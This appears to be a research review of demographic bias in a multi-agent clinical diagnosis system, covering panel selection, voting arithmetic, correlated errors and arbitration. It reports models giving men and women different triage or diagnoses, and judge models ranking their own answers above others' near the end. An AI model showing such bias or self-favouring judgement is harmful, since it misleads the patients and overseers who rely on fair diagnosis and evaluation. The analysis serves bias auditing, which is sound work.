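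| Panel | Votes | KEEP–REFUSE–NEUTRAL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist, pulmonologist, gastroenterologist | KEEP, KEEP, NEUTRAL | 2–0–1 | CAMP accepts the diagnosis |
| Psychiatrist, pulmonologist, gastroenterologist | NEUTRAL, KEEP, NEUTRAL | 1–0–2 | The first judgement stands |

The substitution makes no difference if the attending agent's first judgement was ACCEPT, but if it was REJECT, the second version of the patient loses the diagnosis. In this example, each specialist would vote the same way for either version, so an audit that tested the specialist agents one at a time would find no bias.

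A focus directive could have the same effect without changing the panel. If it steered the cardiologist away from the heart tracing and the cardiologist abstained as a result, the tally would again be 1–0–2.

The first judgement is also a weak safeguard, because it comes from the same model reading the same note. A model that associates women's chest pain with anxiety would be more likely both to recruit the psychiatrist and to have already rejected acute coronary syndrome. Doubt alone would be enough to reject it, because the first judgement leaves out low-confidence diagnoses.

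The substitution matters here because only two members of the original panel voted KEEP. If all three had, CAMP would still have accepted the diagnosis after a specialist who abstained replaced one of them. Both voting patterns occur in the cases Lu and colleagues published. For a woman with bleeding around the brain, the attending agent recruited a neurosurgeon, a neurointensivist and a vascular neurologist. All three voted KEEP on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so CAMP could still have accepted that diagnosis if any one of them had been replaced.

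The specialists on the panel for the man who became unsteady after drinking vodka had less overlap in expertise. The neurologist and vascular surgeon voted KEEP on two correct diagnoses, a blocked vertebral artery and a narrowed carotid artery, while the addiction specialist abstained on both. If a psychiatrist had replaced the vascular surgeon, both diagnoses would probably have depended on the first judgement. The man's drinking justified recruiting an addiction specialist, but that specialist took one of only three places.

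Many changes to a panel would leave the committed decision the same. As an invented example, suppose a counterfactual swap changes the panel for 10% of patients. In 30% of those cases, the new panel sends a particular diagnosis back to the first judgement, and in 20% of these the first judgement differs from the original panel's decision. The swap would then change the decision on that diagnosis for 0.6% of patients (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20). This percentage would be higher if the same bias shaped both the panel and the first judgement. The chance that at least one decision changes is also higher, because each patient has several candidate diagnoses.

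### CAMP's comparison with hospital services

Lu and colleagues' only evidence on panel assembly is a comparison of the specialists chosen with the hospital service that treated each patient. Psychiatrists made up 70% of specialist assignments for psychiatry patients, and obstetrics and gynaecology specialists made up 50% for patients of that service. For neurosurgery, neurology and orthopaedics, the matching specialist made up 35% to 41%. The attending agent did not see the service label.

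Some of the mismatches were reasonable too. Endocrinologists made up a third of the assignments for podiatry patients, which Lu and colleagues attribute to diabetic foot disease. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the agent responds to a patient's medical problems when it picks a panel.

Lu and colleagues did not split their results by patient group, so the match rate can't show whether the agent also responds to demographics. If half of the psychiatry patients were women, an overall match rate of 70% could mean 80% for men and 60% for women. Even results split by sex would need careful interpretation, since a gynaecologist is relevant to far more women than men.

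The comparison is least informative for patients on general services, where the attending agent has the most discretion. No specialty made up more than 18% of the assignments for Medicine or Surgery, as expected when patients' conditions vary so much. There is therefore no obvious correct specialist to compare the agent's choice with.

Hospital services are also an imperfect standard, because the staff who assigned them may have been biased. *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk* cites research suggesting that physicians more often see men's symptoms as physical and women's as psychosocial. If a hospital sent some women with heart disease to psychiatry for this reason, an agent that repeated the mistake would score well on the comparison.

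If the psychiatry figure counts all three places on each panel, psychiatrists filled about two of them on average (0.70 × 3 = 2.1). When two psychiatrists abstain on a physical diagnosis, the remaining specialist cannot get it accepted by consensus, and the first judgement is used. A bias that made the attending agent see more cases as psychiatric could therefore weaken the panel's check for physical illness. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they grouped the specialties or counted the places, so this is only one reading of the figure.

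### An audit of an agent that chooses tools

The closest measured equivalent to assembling a panel of specialists is an agent's choice of software tools. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) audited MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model, called the driver, reads the question and calls a tool, then reads the result and either calls another tool or answers. The tools can classify an image, answer questions about it, write a report, outline structures, produce visualisations or locate a described finding.

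Xu and colleagues tested five drivers: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 2,500 questions from an existing benchmark and 2,000 that they created from 400 X-ray studies. They compared men with women, and patients under 60 with older patients.

Besides differences in the final answers, they measured three kinds of gap within the agent's work:

- **Tool-exposure gap:** the difference in accuracy between two groups on questions where the agent used a particular tool. For tool *A*, it is accuracy(group 1, *A* used) − accuracy(group 2, *A* used).
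- **Tool-transition gap:** the difference in how the agent moves from one tool to the next. For each group, Xu and colleagues estimated the probability that tool *j* follows tool *i*, then subtracted one group's probabilities from the other's.
- **Reasoning gap:** the difference in the written answers, measured by another model's quality score, the number of hedging words such as "possibly", and the number of demographic terms.

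The tool-transition gap is the most relevant to panel assembly because it concerns which source of expertise the agent consults next. Xu and colleagues found larger differences by gender than by age. In their new question set, for instance, the agent often returned from the visualiser to the classifier when the patient was a man. They averaged these patterns over the five drivers, so it is unclear whether every driver behaved this way.

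The accuracy gap and the equalized-odds gap measure differences between groups in the final answers. Equalized odds compares how often the system gives an answer in each group when that answer is correct and when it is wrong. The table shows the results by age on the existing benchmark, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Driver | Accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points | Equalized-odds gap, in points |
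|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.83% | 2.66 (0.13–6.45) | 13.58 (5.91–23.11) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.48% | 1.89 (0.07–5.33) | 12.08 (4.85–21.98) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.26% | 2.10 (0.06–5.99) | 20.79 (8.91–33.72) |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.10% | 2.56 (0.14–6.12) | 10.98 (5.13–19.79) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.60% | 2.37 (0.14–6.01) | 9.89 (4.89–17.24) |

The 20.79-point gap for Qwen3-VL is the largest equalized-odds gap in the study, but its interval is wide. All of the gaps in the table are absolute values, so they would almost always be above zero even if the groups differed only by chance. None of their intervals includes zero, but this is not evidence of a real difference.

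By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an average accuracy gap of about 1.6 points if 2,500 questions were split evenly between two groups and accuracy was 50%. Xu and colleagues resampled their questions 1,000 times and appear to report the average gap over those samples, which would raise the chance figure to about 2.3 points. The accuracy gaps in the table range from 1.89 to 2.66, about what one would expect if age made no difference. The equalized-odds gaps are harder to judge, but chance has a larger effect on the underlying rates because each is based on fewer questions.

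Xu and colleagues report a tool-exposure gap of up to 50 percentage points on questions where the agent used the segmentation tool, which outlines structures in the image, but they don't state how many questions this figure is based on. If the agent used the tool for eight men and eight women, six correct answers for one group and two for the other would produce a 50-point gap. The agent might also use the tool on harder questions for one group, which would create a gap even if the tool worked equally well for both. In the new question set, the largest gaps involved the visualiser instead.

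The reasoning gaps are similarly uncertain. On the existing benchmark, Qwen3-VL's answers for men and women differed by an average of 5.3 hedging words, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 14.4.

*DUCX* also compares different patients rather than two versions of the same patient. Older patients have different illnesses from younger ones, so an agent may have good reasons to use different tools for them. The study is more useful as an example of how to record an agent's intermediate choices than as evidence that demographics change them.

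### Do models refer patients differently?

Tests of referral mostly measure whether a model sends a patient to a specialist, not which one it chooses. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, asked four small models whether patients needed a specialist and whether they needed advanced imaging, while varying race and gender. Neither decision showed a statistically significant difference overall.

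Some individual imaging questions showed large differences. For Llama 3-OpenBioLLM, the probability of recommending a scan differed by more than 15 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups on six of ten questions, and by 35 points on one. Comparing only the highest and lowest of several groups tends to exaggerate the gap, much as taking absolute values does in *DUCX*. All four models had nine billion parameters or fewer and are now old.

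For mental-health referrals, the effect seems to depend on the demographic label. The audits by Omar's and Levartovsky's teams found more referrals for several groups, including some LGBTQIA+ patients. Wang and colleagues found little difference by race in teams of agents. Averaged over four team designs, referral rates for the Black and White versions differed by at most 1.3 percentage points for any of the five models. Each team consisted of five identical emergency physician agents, so recruitment could not have affected the results.

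*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports larger effects. It tested one set of symptoms: persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. It varied only the patient's stated age and gender, and ran each version through each model 30 times.

| Model | Young women sent to the emergency room | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
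| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

Sex is relevant here because one cause of these symptoms, raised pressure in the skull without a tumour, mostly affects young women. That could justify a different leading diagnosis, but the condition can damage sight and needs prompt assessment too. The result shows that recent models can send men and women with the same complaint to different places, and a model that does this might also recruit different specialists for them. It covers only one set of symptoms, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

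The evidence on heart disease is more relevant to the worked example. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 overrepresented men when asked to invent patients with 14 of 15 cardiovascular conditions. The researchers also swapped the patient's gender in 50 real notes from MIMIC-IV-Note, the source of CAMP's cases, and found that GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy differed between the versions. A model that links heart disease with men might be less likely to recruit a cardiologist for a woman, but the study did not ask the models to choose specialists.

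An older test provides similar but much weaker evidence. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard in May 2023 on 19 clinical cases, varying the patient's gender, race and socioeconomic status. In one case, one chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, White men and White women, but not for Black women or Hispanic patients of either sex. The other suggested it for every group except Hispanic men. The researchers kept only the first response to each version, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the differences.

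The evidence on human clinicians is also disputed. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a patient's race and sex affected recommendations for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure for examining the heart's arteries, but notes that later work contested the finding.

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tests how the doctor's demographics, rather than the patient's, affect which physician a model chooses. Models picked one of five doctors from short profiles. They chose doctors with female names 2.5 percentage points more often than those with male names, and doctors with Black, Hispanic and South Asian names 1.3 to 2.9 points more often than those with White names. Results also varied between names within the same group, so some of the effect may come from particular names. CAMP's specialists have no names, so this bias would not arise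 there in the same form.

Testing panel assembly directly would take fairly little computation, because a researcher could run that step alone on two versions of the same note. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has suitable cases. It includes 1,337 cases that require referral, spread over 29 specialties, and gives the patient's gender for most of its cases. Many specialties have few cases, however, so a difference in referrals to one of them would be hard to detect.

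The researcher would also have to check how often the panel changes when the note stays the same. Lu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0 for reproducibility, but that may not be enough. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, one of CAMP's underlying models, through a commercial service at the same setting and found that its answers on identical cases still sometimes changed. The changes affected only two of the six decisions they tracked, hospital admission and referral.

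## Does independent voting cancel a bias that the specialists share?

Once the attending agent has chosen the panel, CAMP's three specialists vote without seeing one another's answers. Voting separately can correct independent mistakes, because two agents that read a case correctly outvote one that misreads it, but it can't correct a bias that all three share. Under some conditions, it widens the gap between two groups of patients.

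### Majority voting by three agents

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simpler system than CAMP, where three agents each answer yes or no and the majority wins. Suppose each agent is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the probability that all three are wrong is *p*³. Adding these gives

panel error = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

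The panel is wrong less often than a single agent if *p* is below one half, and more often if *p* is above one half.

If the agents are wrong slightly more often for one group of patients than for another, the panel's gap between the groups is roughly the agents' gap multiplied by the slope of the formula, 6*p*(1 − *p*). The slope is greater than 1 when *p* is between about 0.21 and 0.79, so voting widens a small gap in that range and narrows it outside. The widening is greatest when *p* is 0.5, where the slope is 1.5.

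| Error of one agent, by group | Gap | Error of the panel, by group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 50.0% and 64.8% | 14.8 points |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 0.7% and 2.8% | 2.1 points |

In the second row, the panel lowers both groups' error rates and cuts the gap in percentage points by more than half. But the ratio of the second group's error rate to the first group's rises from two to almost four. Whether voting appears to reduce or increase the disparity therefore depends on whether an audit reports only the difference or only the ratio.

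Adding agents helps only if each agent is right more than half the time for both groups. If each agent is wrong 45% of the time for one group and 55% for the other, the 10-point gap grows to 15 points with three agents and 24 with nine. With enough agents, the panel would almost always be right about the first group and almost always wrong about the second.

Cases also differ in difficulty, so a model's error rate varies among patients in the same group. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of repeated voting by one model approaches the share of questions on which its most likely answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, adding votes makes the panel more likely to choose it. Suppose a model rejects acute coronary syndrome 40% of the time for a man and 60% for a woman with the same note. A large panel of independent samples would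 accept the diagnosis for nearly every such man and reject it for nearly every such woman.

Many diagnoses are easy enough that voting does not widen a gap between demographic groups, but it is more likely to do so in the ambiguous cases for which developers build panels.

### The same calculation for CAMP

CAMP's result depends on more than one error rate because its specialists can abstain and their conflicts go to arbitration. In the example below, which uses invented probabilities, the diagnosis is correct and the specialists vote independently. They vote KEEP less often and REFUSE more often for group B than for group A, but abstain equally often for both.

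| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of KEEP, REFUSE and NEUTRAL | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Consensus accepts | 63.7% | 43.2% |
| Consensus rejects | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| The first judgement stands | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Goes to arbitration | 25.2% | 43.2% |

For group A, the probability of three KEEP votes, or of two KEEP votes and one abstention, is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.2 = 0.637. The same calculation for group B gives 0.432. The 10-point gap in single votes grows to 20.5 points in direct acceptance.

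Most of the diagnoses that group B loses at this step go to arbitration, so the final gap depends heavily on the arbitrator. Suppose the attending agent accepts the diagnosis in its first judgement 80% of the time for both groups.

| How often the arbitrator accepts | Final acceptance, group A | Final acceptance, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.2% | 86.1% | 6.1 points |
| 50% | 84.6% | 73.1% | 11.5 points |

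The final gap is smaller than the 10-point gap in single votes when the arbitrator accepts the diagnosis more than about 58% of the time. But an arbitrator that accepted nearly everything would also accept incorrect diagnoses. The calculation assumes that the arbitrator and the first judgement treat both groups alike, although the same model produces the first judgement, the votes and the arbitrator's decision.

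The result changes if all three specialists always vote the same way. Group A's diagnosis is then accepted by consensus 70% of the time and goes to the first judgement 20% of the time, so its overall acceptance rate is 86% (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8). The rate for group B is 76%. This 10-point gap equals the difference between the groups in a single specialist's KEEP votes.

Perfect correlation also means that no case reaches arbitration. If a shared bias leads all three specialists to reject a correct diagnosis, CAMP rejects it without calling the arbitrator, so even a perfectly fair arbitrator could not correct the error.

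### How abstention can hide a difference

In the example above, both groups had the same abstention rate, but a bias could make the specialists abstain more often for one group. Lu and colleagues define NEUTRAL as insufficient evidence to judge, so a group with less detailed notes could also receive more abstentions even if the specialists judged the evidence fairly.

Suppose the probabilities of KEEP, REFUSE and NEUTRAL are still 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for group A, but 0.525, 0.075 and 0.4 for group B. Among specialists who take a position, 87.5% vote KEEP in both groups, so an audit that left out abstentions would find no difference.

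However, the system decides the two groups' diagnoses by different routes. Direct acceptance falls from 63.7% for group A to 47.5% for group B, and the share of diagnoses left to the first judgement rises from 10.4% to 35.2%. If the first judgement and the arbitrator each accept 80% of the diagnoses left to them, the final gap between the groups is 3.2 percentage points. If the first judgement accepts 50% and the arbitrator still accepts 80%, the gap is 10.7 points.

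The second assumption is plausible for uncertain diagnoses, which the first judgement tends to omit. Abstention can therefore move patients from a check of several opinions to a single cautious reading.

### Why one model's specialists make similar mistakes

CAMP's three specialists run on the same model and read the same note. A role prompt can change which findings the model emphasises, which diagnoses it considers within its field and when it abstains, but it does not change the model's training or hide the patient's demographics. If the model has learned to associate chest pain in women with anxiety, it may apply that association in both the cardiologist and pulmonologist roles.

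Error correlation measures how much agents make the same mistakes. It is 0 if one agent's errors give no information about another's, and 1 if both agents are wrong on exactly the same cases. *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) reports error correlations between medical specialist agents that use the same underlying language model. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the correlation was 0.690 for agents with the same role and 0.648 for agents with different roles. With a Gemma 4 model, the correlations were 0.667 and 0.644, respectively.

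Coburn and colleagues say the roles measurably reduced correlation, but the differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap for both models. Most of the correlation remained when the roles changed.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that the type of role matters. In a test of whether evidence supports a claim, the errors of an advocate agent and a domain expert agent had correlations of 0.67 to 0.93 across four datasets. A sceptic agent's errors were also highly correlated with the others' on two datasets, but their correlation with the advocate's was only 0.29 and 0.38 on the other two. These agents took turns to speak, so reading earlier answers may account for some of their agreement. CAMP's roles are fields of medicine, so they are more like the domain expert than the sceptic.

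In competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) instructed each voter to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, to try to make their errors less similar. The paper concludes that this approach does not work either.

A correlation can be converted into a number of effective votes, the number of independent votes that would carry about the same information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of agents and *r* is their average error correlation:

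effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The table applies it to Coburn and colleagues' results for Qwen and to Kohli's result for a panel of different models.

| Agents | Error correlation | Three agents | Seven agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same role | 0.690 | 1.26 votes | 1.36 votes | 1.45 votes |
| One model, different roles | 0.648 | 1.31 votes | 1.43 votes | 1.54 votes |
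| Different models | 0.391 | 1.68 votes | 2.09 votes | 2.56 votes |

If CAMP's specialists resemble Coburn's, its three votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. This could explain why accuracy stopped improving beyond three specialists in CAMP's test of panel size, although the test's 200 cases are too few to be sure.

Repeated answers to the same prompt add even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, sampled 28 models several times on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. For samples from one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Latent correlations estimate the similarity of the judgements behind the yes-or-no votes and are usually higher than correlations between the errors themselves. Taking the majority of three samples reduced their measure of loss by only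 0.001 on average.

CAMP's own comparison is less clear. Taking the majority of ten answers from one prompt raised the Macro F1 of Llama-3.1-70B by only 0.23 points over a single answer, but majority voting among agents with identical prompts gained about seven points. Such agents should give nearly identical answers at temperature 0, and Lu and colleagues do not explain the larger gain.

Role prompts may still help find diagnoses that a single agent would miss. In Coburn and colleagues' tests with Qwen-2.5-32B, a team of five specialists found 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for a single agent and 53.7% for 35 samples from one agent. The specialists also discussed the cases, so the gain may not come from their roles alone. Role prompts have less to add in CAMP because it gives every specialist the full list of candidate diagnoses.

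### What partial correlation does to a group gap

Correlation between voters' errors changes how voting affects the gap between groups, but it doesn't always make the gap larger. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for three voters whose errors share a cause. If *P* is the probability that a voter errs on a particular case, and the voters err independently once *P* is fixed, the majority's error rate is the average of 3*P*² − 2*P*³ over all cases. When *P* is either 0 or 1 for every case, this average equals the error rate of a single voter.

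In an intermediate scenario, three agents share one answer on 65% of cases and answer independently on the rest. Their error correlation is 0.65, close to the figures for medical specialist agents.

| Error of one agent, by group | Panel gap, independent votes | Panel gap, correlation of 0.65 | Panel gap, identical votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 14.8 points | 11.7 points | 10 points |
| 5% and 10% | 2.1 points | 4.0 points | 5 points |

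Correlation makes the panel behave more like a single agent. This limits how much voting widens the gap on hard cases or narrows it on easy ones. In the CAMP example, with an arbitrator that accepts 80% of the time, the same pattern of correlation would give a final gap of about 8.6 points, rather than 6.1 with independent votes.

These correlations include errors of all kinds, such as those on cases that are hard for any reader, so they do not isolate a shared demographic bias. Two agents' errors could be highly correlated without any demographic bias. Agents could also share a small bias while the rest of their errors are unrelated.

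### Would specialists built on different models help?

A developer could build each specialist on a different model, but their votes may still not be independent. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models' votes were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

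The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated methods of weighting the votes made little difference, even when they had access to the correct answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Even models that erred independently would agree more often than 33%, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading every specialist to a stronger model may not make the panel more diverse.

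Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared errors. If two agents have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and error correlation *r*, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

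Lowering the correlation between two agents' errors brings only a small benefit. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, then by the formula both are wrong on 9.8% of cases at a correlation of 0.36 and on 8.2% at 0.26. Using a less accurate model to get the lower correlation could easily cancel that gain.

Correlation between agents also limits how accurate a very large panel can be. Li and Hai found average latent correlations of about 0.58 to 0.60 between openly available models from different families. In a simplified version of their statistical model, where all agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many agents is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*a*)/√*r*), where *a* is the accuracy of one agent, *r* is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

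Suppose *r* is 0.6, and single agents are wrong 20% of the time for one group and 30% for another. An infinitely large panel would be wrong about 14% of the time for the first group and 25% for the second. Both error rates would fall, but the gap between them would widen from 10 to about 11 percentage points.

Whether combining different models cancels a demographic bias also depends on the direction of each model's bias. All five of Wang's models were biased in the same direction on race, so a panel that mixed them would probably keep the bias. The models in Young and Matthews's triage audit were not all biased in the same direction on sex, so mixing them might partly cancel that bias, although some of the smaller differences may have been due to chance.

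Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested social bias in mixed groups of models. They asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were real. Some headlines were genuine, and others had one demographic group swapped for another, such as men for women. Simply averaging the models' answers could make the bias worse, because the models were too alike.

Weighting each model separately for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity reduced the bias and improved accuracy. Combining models with people, whose answers were less accurate but more varied, made the bias negligible. The weights have to be learned from examples with known answers, so a hospital would need reliable outcomes for each type of case and patient. These are hard to get if the recorded diagnoses are biased.

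### Fairness in older voting systems

Researchers studied the fairness of voting among predictive models before language-model panels existed. An ensemble combines the outputs of several such models by a fixed rule, usually without any exchange between the models. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) examined 168 ensembles of conventional models on four datasets, including census and credit records.

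In one voting ensemble for credit risk, the rate of favourable predictions differed by 20.3 points between men and women. Removing two of the ensemble's nine members reduced the gap to 14.8 points, even though both were fair when tested alone.

The voting rule also affected fairness. In an ensemble that predicted income, averaging the members' probabilities produced a 14-point gap between men and women, while counting their votes produced a 7-point gap. One member, a decision tree, was less fair than the other three and always gave probabilities of 0 or 1, so averaging gave it more influence. In some of the other ensembles, averaging was fairer. CAMP's router avoids the problem of extreme probabilities because it doesn't use confidence scores, though its arbitrator does.

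Two other early studies were more favourable to ensembles. *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022) found that ensembles helped with fairness mainly by making results more stable, particularly when combined with methods for reducing bias. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) combined neural networks with the same design and training objective that differed in random details of their training. The groups with the worst results gained most as the ensemble grew.

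*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reported less favourable results with the same kind of ensemble. Combining ten networks that classified faces as younger or older raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap between men and women in positive predictions by the same amount. Some other gaps narrowed. On chest X-rays, no gap changed by more than 0.8 points.

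Schweighofer and colleagues trace the uneven gains to differences in how much the networks disagreed about each group. Combining the networks corrected more mistakes for groups on which they disagreed more. The researchers tested this explanation with artificial images and found that the gap grew as they increased the disagreement for one group.

The same effect could make a clinical panel less accurate for one group even if each member is equally accurate for both. Suppose each agent is wrong 20% of the time for every patient, but the error correlation is 0.3 for one group and 0.7 for the other. If the agents share answers as in the earlier example, a majority of three would be wrong 13.3% of the time for the first group and 17.1% for the second. Auditing each agent's accuracy separately would not reveal this difference. None of the studies of language models described here reports error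 correlation by patient group.

### Which votes reduce a group difference?

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested whether more votes reduce bias, though not in medicine. It used Claude and Llama models to represent individual voters in the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and compared the results of one, three and five runs. For Claude in 2012, the error for the worst-represented gender was 8.5 points with both one run and five. Its runs gave the same answer for more than 99% of voters, so there was almost no variation to average out.

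Llama's answers varied more, and its accuracy rose by up to 1.1 points. Its worst-group error changed most for race in 2020, falling from 16.9 to 13.6 points, but that change came from a group of only 89 Native American voters. Neither model's worst-group error changed by a statistically significant amount between one run and five.

Wang and colleagues found similar evidence in emergency cases. Before any discussion between agents, they took the median of five separate answers from one model, which works much like a majority vote. Swapping the patient's race still changed the median in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings, depending on the model. Changes that gave the Black version of the patient more urgent care outnumbered the opposite changes by ratios of 2.4 to 1 to 9 to 1, whereas random variation alone would have split them about evenly.

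Voting can reduce a group difference when its cause varies between the votes. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) proposes rewriting a question in several styles and taking the most common answer, so that the result depends less on how people in a particular group tend to write. CAMP does not do this, because all its specialists read the same text.

Voting can also be used to remove the effect of a patient's demographic label. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes a method that asks a model the same medical question about patients of different races and genders, in up to 12 versions, and takes the most common answer. If the set of versions is the same for every patient and the model always gives the same answer to the same version, changing the original patient's label cannot change the result.

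That method would be risky for diagnoses such as mastitis, where the patient's sex is real evidence. It would also leave proxies such as stigmatising language in all 12 versions, and the model may make the same mistake in each.

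## Can an arbitrator correct a biased vote?

CAMP's arbitrator can correct a biased vote if at least one specialist disagrees with it and the note supports the dissenter. It can also repeat the specialists' bias or add its own. Researchers have not yet measured how often a clinical arbitrator does each of these in different patient groups, so most of the evidence comes from tests of models that judge other models' answers.

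### What the arbitrator reads

The arbitrator sees the full note and each specialist's vote, quote, confidence score and reasons for the contested diagnoses. Its prompt, like the one for the first judgement, rules out diagnoses that the note negates or mentions only as past history. The printed prompt includes neither the attending agent's own first judgement nor the diagnoses that the specialists settled by consensus.

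Besides the mastitis and vodka cases, Lu and colleagues published one other arbitration, for the woman with bleeding around the brain. Her note mentioned a large aneurysm on the left "anterior" side, and the candidate diagnosis was an aneurysm of the left middle cerebral artery. Two specialists voted KEEP because the location and the pattern of bleeding fitted that artery. The neurointensivist voted REFUSE, with a confidence score of 1.0, because the note never named the artery. The arbitrator accepted the diagnosis on the grounds that this objection was about strict labelling and gave no evidence against the location.

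The arbitrator correctly accepted the diagnosis in all three cases. Three selected successes are weak evidence of its error rate, and they don't show whether it can reject a diagnosis.

### Three possible effects on a disparity

Suppose a man and a woman have identical notes about chest pain, and both have acute coronary syndrome. All three specialists vote KEEP for the man. For the woman, two specialists vote REFUSE and attribute the pain to anxiety, while the cardiologist votes KEEP and quotes an abnormal heart tracing.

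The arbitrator can correct this disparity by accepting the woman's diagnosis, because the tracing is stronger evidence than her anxious manner. The mastitis case followed the same pattern. But the arbitrator could not have corrected the disparity if the cardiologist had abstained, because the tally would have been 0–2–1 and CAMP would have rejected the diagnosis without arbitration.

The arbitrator can also pass the disparity on. The cardiologist might quote the tracing for the man and give a confidence score of 0.9, but quote only a vague line about discomfort for the woman and give a score of 0.6. CAMP's prompt includes an instruction to check quotes against the note, but an accurate quote can still omit the most important finding. The arbitrator has the whole note and could find the tracing itself, although the prompt has no instruction to look for missing evidence.

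Confidence scores are harder to check because nothing in the note can confirm them. In the vodka case, the arbitrator discounted the surgeon's argument partly because its confidence score was lower than the neurologist's, though only by 0.1. If a model tends to be slightly less confident about correct diagnoses in one group, small differences like this could decide some of that group's cases. Hiding the patient's demographics from the arbitrator would not remove these differences. In Wang and colleagues' triage teams, neither masking race at the final step nor adding a fairness instruction there reliably reduced the gap.

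Finally, the arbitrator can add its own disparity, because it uses the same backbone model as the specialists and sees the same demographics. Even if the specialists gave identical votes, quotes and reasons for both patients, the arbitrator might accept the tracing as sufficient for the man but require a positive blood test for the woman.

### The attending role checks its own work

The same role makes the first judgement, chooses the panel and arbitrates. These steps are separate calls with different prompts, but they are not independent checks. If the model associates women's chest pain with anxiety, its choice of specialists and directives could encourage arguments for anxiety, which it could then accept when it arbitrates.

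Leaving the first judgement out of the arbitration prompt prevents the arbitrator from simply justifying it. But the arbitrator is still the same model reading the same note under similar instructions, so agreement between the two judgements is only weak evidence that they are correct. Using a different backbone model for the arbitrator would make the check more independent, although different models also share many errors.

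### How reliable are models as judges?

Models tend to prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as

answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

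A positive score means that a model ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so a model doesn't score higher for writing good answers. All eight models had positive scores, with an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, at 2.94. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that they respond to style or reasoning rather than to the model's name. The physicians' review was incomplete, so it is unclear whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

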